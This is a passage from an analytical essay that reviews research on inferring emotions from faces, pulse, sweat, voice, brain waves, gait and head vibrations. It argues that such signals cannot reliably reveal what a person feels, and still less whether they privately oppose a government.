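The man in the hall did move his face, so his case raises the problem of specificity, which is that the same movement can accompany different feelings. For example, people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy, and they often use one to signal friendliness or submission. In another experiment, participants smiled both during a task designed to delight them and during one meant to frustrate them.

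The most detailed evidence on scowls comes from actors. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 photographs that Howard Schatz took of 155 professional actors. Schatz had given the actors scenes to play, such as a biker who leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. The researchers asked 839 people to read the scenes, without seeing the photographs, and rate how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions, then used the ratings to assign each scene to one emotion. Three trained coders recorded the action units in each face.

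To compare an actor's face with the predicted expression, the researchers calculated a match score:

m = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in the actor's face + action units in the predicted expression)

Partial matches count towards the score. One version of the predicted anger expression consists of action units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips). An actor who only lowered his brows would match one of these units and score 2 × 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.40. An actor who also tightened his lids would match two and score 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. Real scores could differ somewhat because the researchers took the median over several published versions of each expression.

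Even so, the typical score was below 0.40 for most emotions. Only fear (0.44), surprise (0.44), happiness (0.50) and awe (0.63) scored higher, and the result for awe is based on two photographs. Le Mau and colleagues call scores from 0.40 to 0.69 "moderate reliability", using the same cut-offs as Barrett and colleagues. Those cut-offs do not fit these scores well, because they concern how often the expected expression appears, whereas a score of 0.40 means that two expressions partly overlap.

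Le Mau and colleagues report that actors portraying anger scowled about 30 per cent of the time, which agrees with their reading of the research on people who were really angry. About half of all the actors' scowls came in scenes that were not angry, and would have misled an observer who took them as signs of anger. Le Mau and colleagues call this a 50 per cent false positive rate, although that term usually means the share of actors in non-angry scenes who scowled.

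Half is still well above chance. Only 128 of the 604 scenes, or 21 per cent, were angry, so a scowl more than doubled the probability that an actor was playing anger. How useful a scowl is as evidence of anger also depends on how common anger is to begin with. If 5 per cent of an audience were angry and scowls were as informative as they were in these photographs, a scowl would raise the probability of anger to about 16 per cent, so a scowling member of the audience would probably not be angry.

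Basic emotion theorists generally expect strong emotions to produce clearer expressions, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenes. The actors' faces matched the predicted expressions no better, and the average share of misleading faces, across the nine expressions they could test, rose from 58 to 77 per cent. One reason may be that the intense scenes evoked more emotions at once. A woman confronting the lover who rejected her, with his wife beside him, may well feel anger, shame and grief together.

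An actor shows what he thinks an audience will believe, not necessarily what he feels, and still photographs lose the timing of a movement. All the actors worked in North America. Some scenes contained words such as "angry", although Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* quotes Barrett, one of the study's authors, as saying that they contained no emotion words. If anything, such words would have pushed the actors towards the standard expressions, which makes the variety of the results more striking.

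### Evidence from other cultures

If the predicted expressions evolved to signal emotions, they should appear everywhere, including in societies with little exposure to Western films and advertising. Barrett and colleagues looked for studies that had tested this by measuring people's spontaneous expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies, and found none.

Researchers have instead studied how people pose expressions and how others judge them. In the best-known work, Ekman read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were in the story. He then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. Guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time. The students picked the intended emotion 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 per cent for sadness, 51 per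 cent for anger, 46 per cent for disgust, 27 per cent for surprise and 18 per cent for fear. Most of these results support Ekman, because the Americans could read several emotions in the faces of strangers from a very different society, though the strangers were trying to communicate them.

Ekman also photographed the Fore in daily life, and used his knowledge of each situation to decide which emotion the photograph showed. Decades later, other researchers showed the photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea. The islanders gave the faces Ekman's labels no more often than chance, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine. In related work, both Trobrianders and Māori in New Zealand read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat to do harm.

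These results depend on how researchers ask the question. Studies of remote societies up to 2008 that had people choose a word from a short list found moderate or strong support for universal expressions. Later studies using the same kind of task found weaker support, and later studies that let people answer freely found none. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found "little evidence of universal emotion perception". The Hadza hunt and gather their food, as people did when the expressions supposedly evolved. All of these studies test what observers see in a face. They weaken the idea that people everywhere read expressions the same way, but they don't establish how Trobrianders or Hadza move their faces when they are angry.

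The largest body of evidence for the view that facial movements reveal feelings comes from Alan Cowen and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2020) reproduces in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*. They used neural networks to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and to classify the context of each video, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Each kind of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This is hard to explain if faces vary without any pattern, or if each culture invents its own expressions. People filmed the videos for their own purposes, so the usual objection to laboratory studies does not apply.

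Cowen and colleagues measured the connection between facial expressions and situations. They did not ask the people in the videos how they felt, so they could not measure the connection between expressions and feelings. The study's neural network learned to classify expressions from human raters' judgements, so the results depend on the raters' assumptions about faces. The main finding is also consistent with the constructionist view that people fit their expressions to the situation. For example, a bride may smile because she is happy or because people usually smile at weddings.

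A 2024 experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, partly answers this objection because it linked people's facial expressions to their emotional experiences. The researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to what they saw, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished emotional experiences. They used a network that measured 31 action units and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face, to determine which movements made up each dimension. Twelve dimensions are more than Ekman's short list of emotions would suggest, which strengthens the case that faces carry fine-grained information. However, a pattern across tens of thousands of videos can be real but too weak to show what a person feels in any one of them.

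### What the two camps still dispute

In *Debate*, an exchange with their critics Fridlund and Russell, Keltner and Cordaro defend a revised basic emotion theory but write that "there are emotions that do not have distinct facial expressions". They argue that researchers relied too heavily on the face, and that people also signal emotion through gaze, voice, touch and movements of the head and body, and through how all of these unfold over time. If they are right, a still image of a face leaves out much of the evidence, and low figures for faces alone don't refute the theory.

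Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they regard a scowl as one expression of anger among many. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they contradict each other much less than they think.

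The main dispute is about why facial expressions of the same emotion vary. Basic emotion theorists think that anger has a typical expression, which other factors alter. People follow display rules, learned conventions about who may show which feelings to whom. They also suppress or exaggerate their expressions, their facial movements differ by region somewhat as accents do, and their facial muscles differ. Some of the apparent variation is also measurement error. Constructionists think that there is no typical underlying expression, so an angry person's smile can express anger as much as a scowl does.

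If Ekman is right, an engineer building a detector might learn a culture's display rules and correct for them, or search for brief traces of the expression a person is trying to hide. If Barrett is right, there may be nothing hidden to recover. But anger that a person hides from officials is equally hard for a camera to detect under both theories, and the existing figures already include the effects of display rules and suppression, at least at the strength they have in laboratories.

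### What context can restore

Much of the evidence counts only against reading a face in isolation. A quick raise of the eyebrows, for example, uses action units 1 and 2, which belong to the proposed expressions of surprise, fear, sympathy and awe. It also serves as a greeting, a way of flirting, a sign of thanks and, among Samoans, a way of saying yes. Japanese adults consider it rude as a greeting. Nobody could choose between these meanings from the eyebrows alone, but someone who knew the people and the occasion often could. Observers likewise needed to know more than the facial movement to interpret the smiles of the judo winners and the scowls of actors in scenes without anger.

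Le Mau and colleagues measured how much context contributes to judgments of emotion. In addition to the people who had rated the scenes alone, 842 people rated the actors' faces alone and 845 rated each face together with its scene. Ratings of the scene alone had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the combination, compared with 0.66 for ratings of the face alone. So people used both but relied more on the scene. Anger was the only emotion for which the face contributed at least as much as the scene. The study could not establish that the observers' ratings were correct.

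The result also points to a risk for developers who want to add context to their software. A system that relies mostly on the scene can seem to read faces well when it is mainly guessing what people in that situation usually feel. It would label mourners at a funeral as sad and usually be right, even if it ignored their faces.

Information about the situation cannot help a method that depends on visible expressions when a person shows none. Forty-seven of the 55 judo winners in the smaller study did not produce the smile researchers were looking for, and the software detected no reaction in 15 of the 24 simulator passengers whose faces it analysed. Faces can still provide some evidence of emotion, since some people do react, but an expressionless face is poor evidence that someone feels nothing.

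The lack of an independent measure of emotion also affects every kind of facial inference. Even a system that analyzes a person's surroundings as well as their face has to learn from someone's judgment of the right answer. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, makes a related argument about software trained on annotators' labels. Annotators disagree partly because there are too few of them and partly because an expression really is ambiguous, and adding annotators reduces only the uncertainty that comes from having too few. Inoshita argues that with realistic numbers of annotators nobody can reliably measure the ambiguity that remains in a single case, and that a confident label from the software is no evidence that the software has measured it. Inoshita concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say about it, on the premise that nobody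 should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover. The argument defines the meaning of an emotion by what observers would call it, so it does not test whether observers are right about the feeling, but it does undercut the idea that better software could settle the matter by becoming more certain.

In the hall, the context that would help is also the hardest to get. A system could take account of the leader's words, but everyone in the audience hears the same speech. To work out why one man is frowning and his neighbour is not, it would need information about how they differ, such as how each man usually looks when listening, whether he slept badly and whether he can read the slides.

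## Whether voice, heart rate, brain waves and movement do better

A system could analyse the voice, pulse or movements of someone who keeps their face still. The main argument for using these signals is that people control their bodies less easily than their faces. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 19 collections of pulse and sweat recordings, calls such signals "a direct, involuntary window into emotional states". Involuntary signals are harder to fake, which answers one objection to facial analysis, but they can still have many causes.

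### Pulse and sweat

Remote photoplethysmography measures a pulse with an ordinary video camera. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin's small vessels. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin darkens very slightly. Nobody can see the change, but software can detect it by averaging the colour of thousands of pixels on the forehead or cheeks in each frame. It then filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat and finds the strongest remaining rhythm. If the colour rises and falls 1.6 times a second, the heart rate is 96 beats a minute. To get a stress score, developers feed the heart rate, and often the variation in time between beats, into a classifier trained on people doing stressful and restful tasks.

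The measurement can fail if the person moves, the lights flicker or video compression erases the small changes in colour. It is also harder on dark skin, because melanin absorbs much of the light before it reaches the blood. Even if engineers solved all of this and the camera always agreed with a chest strap, it would not show why the man's pulse was 96. He might be furious with the speaker, but he might also have run for the bus, drunk two coffees or noticed the camera. The strap would read 96 in every case, so comparing the camera with it can't identify the cause.

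A pulse of 96 may also be normal for the person being measured. Singh and colleagues scaled each participant's readings to that person's own range before training their models. A camera at an entrance could not do this for a stranger. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) notes that models often perform much worse on people they were not trained on, mainly because people's bodies respond so differently to emotion.

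Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands are active. A device measures it by passing a weak current between two electrodes on the fingers or wrist, and software converts the number and size of brief rises into a score for stress or arousal. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance is more closely tied to arousal than to whether an emotion is pleasant. An ecstatic supporter and a furious opponent could therefore produce similar readings. Someone who is simply hot could too, because heat also causes sweating. The sensor has to touch the skin, so an agency can't use it on a crowd unless each person wears one.

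### Whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern

Even if no single measurement identifies anger, a combination might. Researchers call such a combination a fingerprint. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants to look for fingerprints. The studies provoked emotions, for example with films or memories, and measured how people's bodies changed from a resting baseline.

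These are the average changes for three common measures, in standard deviations. The blood pressure figure for disgust rests on only two samples.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
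| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

Siegel and colleagues found no bodily change specific to one emotion. Blood pressure rose even in conditions meant to provoke no emotion. Faster breathing came closest to a sign of anger, with an average change of 1.47, but it also accompanied fear (0.91), and the studies of anger differed widely.

Siegel and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the emotion from all the measures together. It was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5 per cent. Since 75 of the cases were anger, a program that always answered "anger" would have done almost as well. The classifier correctly labelled 46 of the 75 anger cases, but it also labelled 43 of the other 166 cases as anger. The test was rough because most studies had recorded only a few of the measures, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values, and because each case was a group average rather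 than one person's readings.

Other researchers read the evidence differently. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* relies on a review of 134 studies by Sylvia Kreibig, who found a typical response to anger that included a faster, less variable heartbeat and higher diastolic blood pressure. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the most common direction of change without giving larger studies more weight. But both reviews found that the heart usually beats faster in anger. A raised pulse is therefore a somewhat reliable sign of anger, but it isn't specific to anger, because the pulse also rises in fear, happiness and sadness.

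Some basic emotion theorists argue that emotions produced in the laboratory are too weak to create a clear fingerprint, but that one would appear in real life. The 2018 meta-analysis covered only laboratory studies, so it can't rule this out. Siegel and colleagues, who conducted it, favour the constructionist explanation that the body prepares for whatever the situation requires, so shouting in anger and freezing in anger involve different bodily changes. They acknowledge that few studies have varied the situation enough to test this directly.

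A later competition, described by Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, set an easier task than naming emotions. Twelve teams had to predict how pleasant and how energised 30 people felt while watching eight videos, as the viewers had reported with a joystick. The teams worked from sensor recordings of heart activity, breathing, sweat, skin temperature and muscle activity, including two muscles in the face. Their models always beat random guesses, but they beat a simple model that always gave the average rating in only 46 per cent of tests. Only three of the 12 teams beat the average when predicting feelings during a video their models had not trained on, even though the training data included another video meant to provoke the same emotion.

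The organisers then replaced the bodily signals with random numbers and retested three promising models. Most of the predictions got worse, so the signals carried information about feelings. But real signals improved the predictions by at most 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. The participants sat still in a laboratory and wore the sensors willingly.

### How a polygraph compares questions

Security agencies have long measured bodily arousal to look for lies. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily response occurs only when people lie, so examiners commonly compare how a person responds to two kinds of question.

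Suppose someone has leaked a party document. The examiner asks an official a relevant question, "Did you leak the document?", and a comparison question, such as "Have you ever betrayed someone's trust?" Almost everyone has, but the examiner encourages the official to deny it. An innocent official should worry more about the comparison question, because he is probably lying or unsure when he answers no, while a guilty one should worry more about the leak. The examiner repeats the questions several times and scores which kind of question produces larger responses.

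Comparing a person's responses to different questions is better than judging a single reading, because it allows for a naturally fast pulse or sweaty hands. But arousal still isn't specific to lying. An innocent official who knows that the accusation could send him to prison may respond more strongly to the question about the leak, and the machine records the same rise whether a person fears exposure or fears that nobody will believe him. A guilty official can also distort the result by biting his tongue during the comparison questions. A camera in a hall can't make this comparison at all, because nobody has asked the audience any questions.

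Newer sensors record different signs of arousal but do not solve this problem. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes most studies of alternative measures as small or poorly controlled. One pilot study of thermal imaging tested 30 army trainees in a mock crime, again using comparison questions.

### The voice

Software that infers emotion from the voice measures pitch, loudness, the speed of speech and the length of pauses, so it cannot assess someone who listens in silence. A classifier compares these measurements with recordings that people have labelled. High pitch and fast speech tend to go with excitement of any kind, so joy, fear and anger can produce similar measurements. Pitch and tempo also vary with age, sex, language and background noise. The labels usually record the emotion an actor intended or a listener heard, which may not match what the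 speaker felt. Labelled photographs of faces have the same problem.

Voice stress analysis is a bolder use of the voice, because its makers have promoted it as a way of detecting lies. Voluntary muscles tremble about ten times a second as nerves adjust their tension, and the original theory is that stress suppresses this tremor in the larynx. The first important product, the Psychological Stress Evaluator, appeared in 1971. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer followed in the late 1980s and became popular with American police. *Ability of the Vericator™ to Detect Smugglers at a Mock Security Checkpoint* (Brown, Senter and Ryan, 2003) reports that in earlier tests the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer detected deception no better than chance. Its results also did not match well-established bodily measures of stress.

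Brown and colleagues tested Vericator, a newer program that analysed the whole vocal signal instead of the tremor. They set up a mock checkpoint in a federal building in South Carolina and randomly chose some volunteers to smuggle material through it. A federal inspector questioned everyone while the software judged their answers, using a fixed script for some volunteers and asking follow-up questions of others:

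| Interview | Smugglers flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 3 of 26 (12%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |
| With follow-up questions | 6 of 33 (18%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The software flagged a smaller share of mock smugglers than of innocent people in both kinds of interview, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Later analyses of the recordings gave widely varying results, and Brown and colleagues thought that the software might improve. The volunteers also had much less to fear than real smugglers. The researchers worked for the Defense Department's polygraph institute, so they had professional ties to a rival technique. Still, the study directly tested the use that a security agency would care about, and there appears to be no comparable public test of current voice-emotion software at a checkpoint.

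### Brain waves

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Software divides the recording into frequency bands, from delta waves (1 to 4 cycles a second) to gamma waves (above 30), and calculates how strong each band is at each electrode. A classifier then learns which combinations of band strengths go with which emotion label.

*Investigating Patterns for Self-Induced Emotion Recognition from EEG Signals* reports significant differences between self-induced emotions in the gamma band, at electrodes over the temples, forehead and back of the head, but not in the three slowest bands. Muscles in the jaw, forehead and neck also produce electrical activity at gamma frequencies, so a clenched jaw can look like a brain signal unless researchers carefully remove the muscle activity from the recording.

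The patterns also differ from person to person, which is a bigger problem for security use. In *An EEG-Guided Olfactory Interface*, a classifier choosing among six emotional states was right 45.1 per cent of the time when it had trained on the same person, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. On people it had not trained on, accuracy fell to between 17.7 and 18.5 per cent. Adjusting for each new person's readings raised it only to 23.1 per cent. An agency would therefore need to record a suspect in several known emotional states before it could hope to identify an unknown one.

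EEG may still give finer information about emotions than a pulse does. *Emotion recognition based on the temporal patterns of electroencephalogram signals* cites studies in which emotions with similar valence and arousal produced distinguishable brain activity. But such studies can make the method look better than it is. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out that researchers usually start with a list of emotions and choose films or music that they expect to evoke the most typical instances of each. A mixed or muted feeling during a political speech would be much harder to identify.

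### Gait, posture and tiny head movements

To analyse gait, software locates a person's joints in each frame of video, connects them into a stick figure and measures features such as walking speed, stride length and arm swing. It can also measure posture, such as a slumped back or a lowered head. A classifier then uses the measurements to assign an emotion label.

*As You Are, So Shall You Move Your Head* (2019) quotes an earlier study of actors that found some postures and movements specific to particular emotions. But the differences between emotions partly reflected how energetic the emotions were, and the actors differed markedly in how they habitually moved. Injuries, heavy bags and bad shoes also change how people walk in everyday life. There appears to be no published independent test of whether gait software can find hostile people in a crowd.

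VibraImage, software that the Russian biometrics researcher Viktor Minkin has developed since about 2000, analyses a short video of a person's head for movements almost too small to see. The head vibrates because of the neck muscles, the circulation and the reflexes that keep the body balanced, and Minkin believes that a "vestibulo-emotional reflex" links these movements to mental states. The software converts the vibrations into 12 scores, including aggression, stress, suspiciousness and charm. In *Suspect AI*, Wright (2020) describes taking the test at the offices of its Japanese distributor. Wright scored 52.4 for aggression, just above the normal range of 20 to 50, and a director said that Wright was potentially "a very aggressive person" without knowing it.

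Minkin and a colleague have also proposed using the method to test people's loyalty to a state, perhaps as a condition of getting a visa. They describe such loyalty as a personal characteristic like a fingerprint. They have not explained why a particular vibration should correspond to aggression, let alone to loyalty.

Wright found 287 results for "vibraimage" on Google Scholar in January 2020. People with a strong commercial interest in the technology had written a large proportion of them, and many assumed that the method worked. Wright describes one independent study, in which Ōkubo and colleagues (2018) compared VibraImage scores with established psychological questionnaires and found almost no significant correlations. They concluded that they didn't know what the software was measuring and so couldn't rule out that it might detect a suspect.

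The only other paper Wright found on the system's accuracy was by Minkin, who compared head-movement measurements from different versions of the software and reported very little error. That result is evidence that the software measures movement consistently, but it doesn't establish that a vibration comes from aggression. In a reply quoted in The Conversation's *AI is being used to profile people from their head vibrations*, Minkin said that the method rests on "understandable physics" and transparent equations, but a transparent equation can still convert a head movement into the wrong emotion.

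The manufacturer claims 95 per cent accuracy in screening visitors to the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Biometric Update's *Shake your head all you want* reports that most of the people caught had contraband or no ticket. Inspectors could confirm either without knowing anything about a person's emotions, and the claim does not include how many people with contraband the system missed. Wright found no independent test of how well the system picks out suspects.

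### Whether combining signals solves the problem

Because each signal is weak on its own, developers often combine several, which engineers call fusion. This works well when the signals' errors are independent. A passing lorry may spoil the voice recording and a flickering lamp may spoil the pulse reading, but they are unlikely to push both scores in the same direction at once.

Suppose each channel gives a suspicion score. For calm, innocent people, the scores average 0, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The system averages the channels and flags anyone whose average is above 15. If the errors are independent, the average of n channels has a standard deviation of 10/√n, which is 5 for four channels.

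Now suppose an innocent man is afraid of the police. His pulse quickens, he sweats, his voice rises and his head trembles, and each score goes up by 20 points. The average of four scores that are each 20 points too high is also 20 points too high:

| Number of channels | Random error in the average | Chance of flagging a calm innocent person | Chance of flagging a frightened innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
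| 1 | 10 | 7% | 69% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 16 | 2.5 | Almost 0% | 98% |

The extra channels make the system less likely to flag calm people and more likely to flag frightened ones. A company that tested the system only on relaxed volunteers would see just the improvement. Running up a flight of stairs would also make a person more likely to be flagged if it raised all the scores.

Real systems can weight the channels instead of averaging them, and a classifier could learn to separate exertion from fear if the two produced different combinations of signals and it had reliably labelled training examples of both. Data on the cause of the arousal would help more than another measure of arousal. For example, a motion sensor could show that the man had just been running. But it is hard to think of a sensor that separates fear of the police from guilt, and guilty people may well be afraid of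 the police too.

The comparison by Singh and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that more signals are always better. Models using skin conductance alone did best in 12 of the 19 collections for arousal and in 13 for valence. Adding the pulse often didn't help, although it seemed to reduce noise in real-life recordings. One of the clearer gains came in a collection where people lifted a chair, walked, ran and jumped, and the labels were based on the task. The best F1 score for arousal there was 0.77 with skin conductance, 0.81 with the pulse and 0.88 with both, but the models may have learned in large part to recognise exercise.

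More elaborate fusion methods may do better, but their developers have mostly tested them under favourable conditions. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) evaluates one such method on people left out of the training data, but they had taken part in the same controlled or semi-controlled experiments as the people in it. The researchers did not test whether a model trained in one experiment worked in another. For the man in the hall, a system might combine a frown, a fast pulse and a restless head and report agitation with high confidence, but he would show the same signs if he needed to leave and was afraid to stand up during the speech.

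## From a feeling to a political opinion

Suppose engineers solved every problem with faces, voices and pulses, and a system could report exactly what each person in the hall felt and how strongly. It correctly reports that the frowning man is angry. The argument that he is a dissident would then run as follows:

1. The man is angry.
2. He is angry at the government.
3. People who are angry at the government oppose it.
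4. So he opposes the government.

Even a perfect emotion recognition system would establish only what a person felt. An agency that stops suspecting people because they stayed calm also assumes that opponents would have been angry.

The agency could try to avoid these premises by using statistics. If opponents get angry during such speeches much more often than supporters do, anger is evidence of opposition even when nobody knows what it is about. Even with a perfect emotion reader, somebody would still have to measure how often each group gets angry, using people whose true opinions were known.

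### What the anger is about

Emotions usually have an object, such as the person someone is angry at or the thing they fear, and this object can differ from the emotion's cause. A man with a toothache may get angry at a speaker for going on too long, mostly because the pain has made him irritable. His pulse and brows would not show whom he is angry at or why.

An emotion recognition system could correctly give four people listening to a leader's speech the same anger score, seven out of ten, even though only one of them opposes the government. The first thinks the leader is a tyrant, and the second has a toothache. The third is furious at the saboteurs the leader is denouncing, and the fourth adores the leader but thinks he is too lenient with them.

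Matching the anger to moments in the speech would help only a little, because a zealous supporter and an opponent may react to the same sentence. If 30 per cent of the leader's supporters but only 10 per cent of his opponents got angry when he described an attack by a foreign enemy, anger at that moment would be evidence of loyalty.

Researchers who analyse text have separate terms for the two things that a search for dissent tends to confuse. Sentiment is whether the tone of a passage is positive or negative. Stance is whether the writer is for or against a particular target. Compare these sentences:

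- "I am furious that vandals tore down the president's posters."
- "What a wonderful evening, with the whole square calling on the president to resign."

The first has negative sentiment but a favourable stance towards the president, and the second has positive sentiment but a hostile stance. Software can often identify the stance because the sentences mention the president and describe what happened. A face or a pulse gives at most the equivalent of sentiment, so a program that sorted these two writers by emotion alone would flag the one who favours the president.

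### Calm opponents and hidden opinions

Opposition to a government is a judgement about who should rule or how, and people can hold it without much feeling. A lawyer who believes that the last election was unlawful may be calm about it. Another opponent may enjoy a leader's speech because the leader is embarrassing himself. A system that searched for anger would miss both, however accurately it recognised emotions.

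People who do feel strongly have reasons to hide it. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran develops his idea of preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. On Kuran's account, people deciding what to say in public weigh the rewards and punishments they may receive from others against the discomfort of being dishonest. One person's voice rarely changes government policy, so the policy may hardly affect what they choose to say. Someone who hates the regime can therefore applaud it for years, and so can most of their neighbours, each of whom may think the others are sincere.

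This leaves rulers as badly informed as everyone else. The Taiwanese political scientist Hung Ching-fu thinks that dictators "keep out of touch with the people" despite their enormous powers (quoted in Huang, 2022, *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*). Emotion recognition seems to offer them a way to find out whether the people who applaud them mean it.

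Preference falsification would still be possible even if a system read emotions perfectly, because people can change what they feel as well as what they show. A listener who spends a speech remembering his daughter's wedding really is happy. The system would correctly report his happiness, but the agency would wrongly conclude that he liked the speech. People would have more reason to learn to do this once they knew that someone was measuring their feelings.

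Kuran's work also bears on the last step of the inference chain, from opinion to conduct. In a simplified version of Kuran's model, ten people all dislike the government, and each will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, but nobody joins because nobody has a threshold of 1. If one person with a threshold of 2 has a bad week and becomes willing to join a single protester, there are two protesters, which is enough for the next person to join, and eventually all ten protest. The other nine people's feelings are the same in both cases. An agency that knew everyone's emotions but not these thresholds could not have predicted which would happen.

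### Mistaking fear of disbelief for guilt

A security agency may look for fear instead of anger, on the theory that people with something to hide fear discovery. But, as with the polygraph, an innocent person's fear of not being believed can look the same. Ekman calls mistaking that fear for a sign of guilt the Othello error. In Shakespeare's play, Othello accuses his wife Desdemona of adultery and tells her that her supposed lover is dead. She is distressed, partly because he was the only man who could have cleared her. Othello correctly sees her distress but takes it as proof of adultery.

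Measuring emotion more accurately does not correct this error. If 90 per cent of guilty suspects and 80 per cent of innocent ones are frightened during questioning, a detector that identified fear perfectly would flag both groups at those rates. The flag is useful only to the extent that the rates differ, and the difference is likely to shrink as the police become more frightening. Fear would then be least informative in the states that punish dissent most harshly. Using it as evidence would also put people with a particular reason to fear the police at a disadvantage, such as members of a minority whom they often stop.

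Investigators of a specific act can sometimes avoid relying on a suspect's fear by checking whether the suspect reacts to details that only the culprit would know, such as the name of a leaked file. An opinion usually has no such details, so this method does not work for finding people who privately oppose the government.

Some vendors nevertheless promise to infer people's motives from their bodies. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports on an exhibition in Beijing where equipment firms said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". But police cannot tell from a vital sign such as a fast pulse what caused it, let alone what a suspect's motive is.

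### Predicting politics from reactions to a debate

Some researchers have predicted people's political preferences from their faces clearly better than chance. *Measuring Voter's Candidate Preference Based on Affective Responses to Election Debates*, by McDuff, El Kaliouby, Picard and colleagues, describes the experiment most like the scene in the hall. The team worked with the emotion-recognition company Affectiva. Volunteers watched up to five clips from the last debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in 2012 while their own webcams filmed them. After each clip, they chose the candidate they preferred.

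The researchers' software measured smiles, smirks (one-sided smiles) and valence in 611 usable recordings. A classifier then predicted each person's preferred candidate from the highest valence in each tenth of the recording and the total amount of smiling and smirking. Among eligible voters, it was right 73.8 per cent of the time on a test set balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. If the aim were to find Romney supporters, it would have identified 68 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the other candidate's supporters. The classifier did almost as well on voters who had no party or called themselves independent.

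This study is the best evidence that emotional reactions can reveal political preferences. It works because its design supplies much of what a facial expression leaves out, which is what the person is reacting to. The two groups' faces differed most when Obama mocked Romney's complaint that the Navy had too few ships. Someone who smiles at that moment is probably smiling at the joke, and people enjoy jokes more when they are about the other side's candidate. A state could copy the method by showing people a speech and recording how they react to each line.

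An agency would have trouble reproducing the study's conditions. The volunteers were at home, had agreed to be filmed and had no reason to fear either answer. McDuff and colleagues also found that similar expressions meant different things in different clips. Smirks during Obama's joke usually grew into smiles, while those during a clip about trade with China led to more varied and generally more negative expressions. The classifier learned from other viewers of the same clip, so an agency would need honest answers from a new group of viewers for each new speech. The reported accuracy may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the results themselves to choose the cut-off between the candidates.

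### Predicting politics from photographs

Other studies look for a direct link between faces and political orientation, without measuring emotion. The largest, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from a dating website and Facebook in the United States, Canada and Britain. A facial recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a statistical model learned which numbers went with calling oneself liberal or conservative. Given one liberal and one conservative American from the dating site, the model could tell which was which 72 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a difference of 0.83 standard deviations between the two groups' scores, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. People manage about 55 per cent on similar tasks. When Kosinski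 compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the model's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average.

Emotional expressions contributed little to the predictions. A model using only the expressions that software detected in the Facebook pictures was right for 57 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for the full set of numbers. Liberals were somewhat more likely to look surprised and less likely to look disgusted. The expression scores came from Face++, the service that Rhue found to rate Black basketball players as angrier than white ones. Since race is also related to political orientation in the United States, the 57 per cent may partly reflect race.

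People also choose much of what appears in their profile pictures, such as make-up, beards and camera angles. To exclude these choices, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory for *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024). The participants wore black T-shirts, took off their jewellery and make-up, shaved, pulled back their hair and relaxed their faces. When the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, the model's predictions correlated at 0.22 with the participants' answers to a political questionnaire. The researchers compare this with the correlation of about 0.20 between job interviews and success at work.

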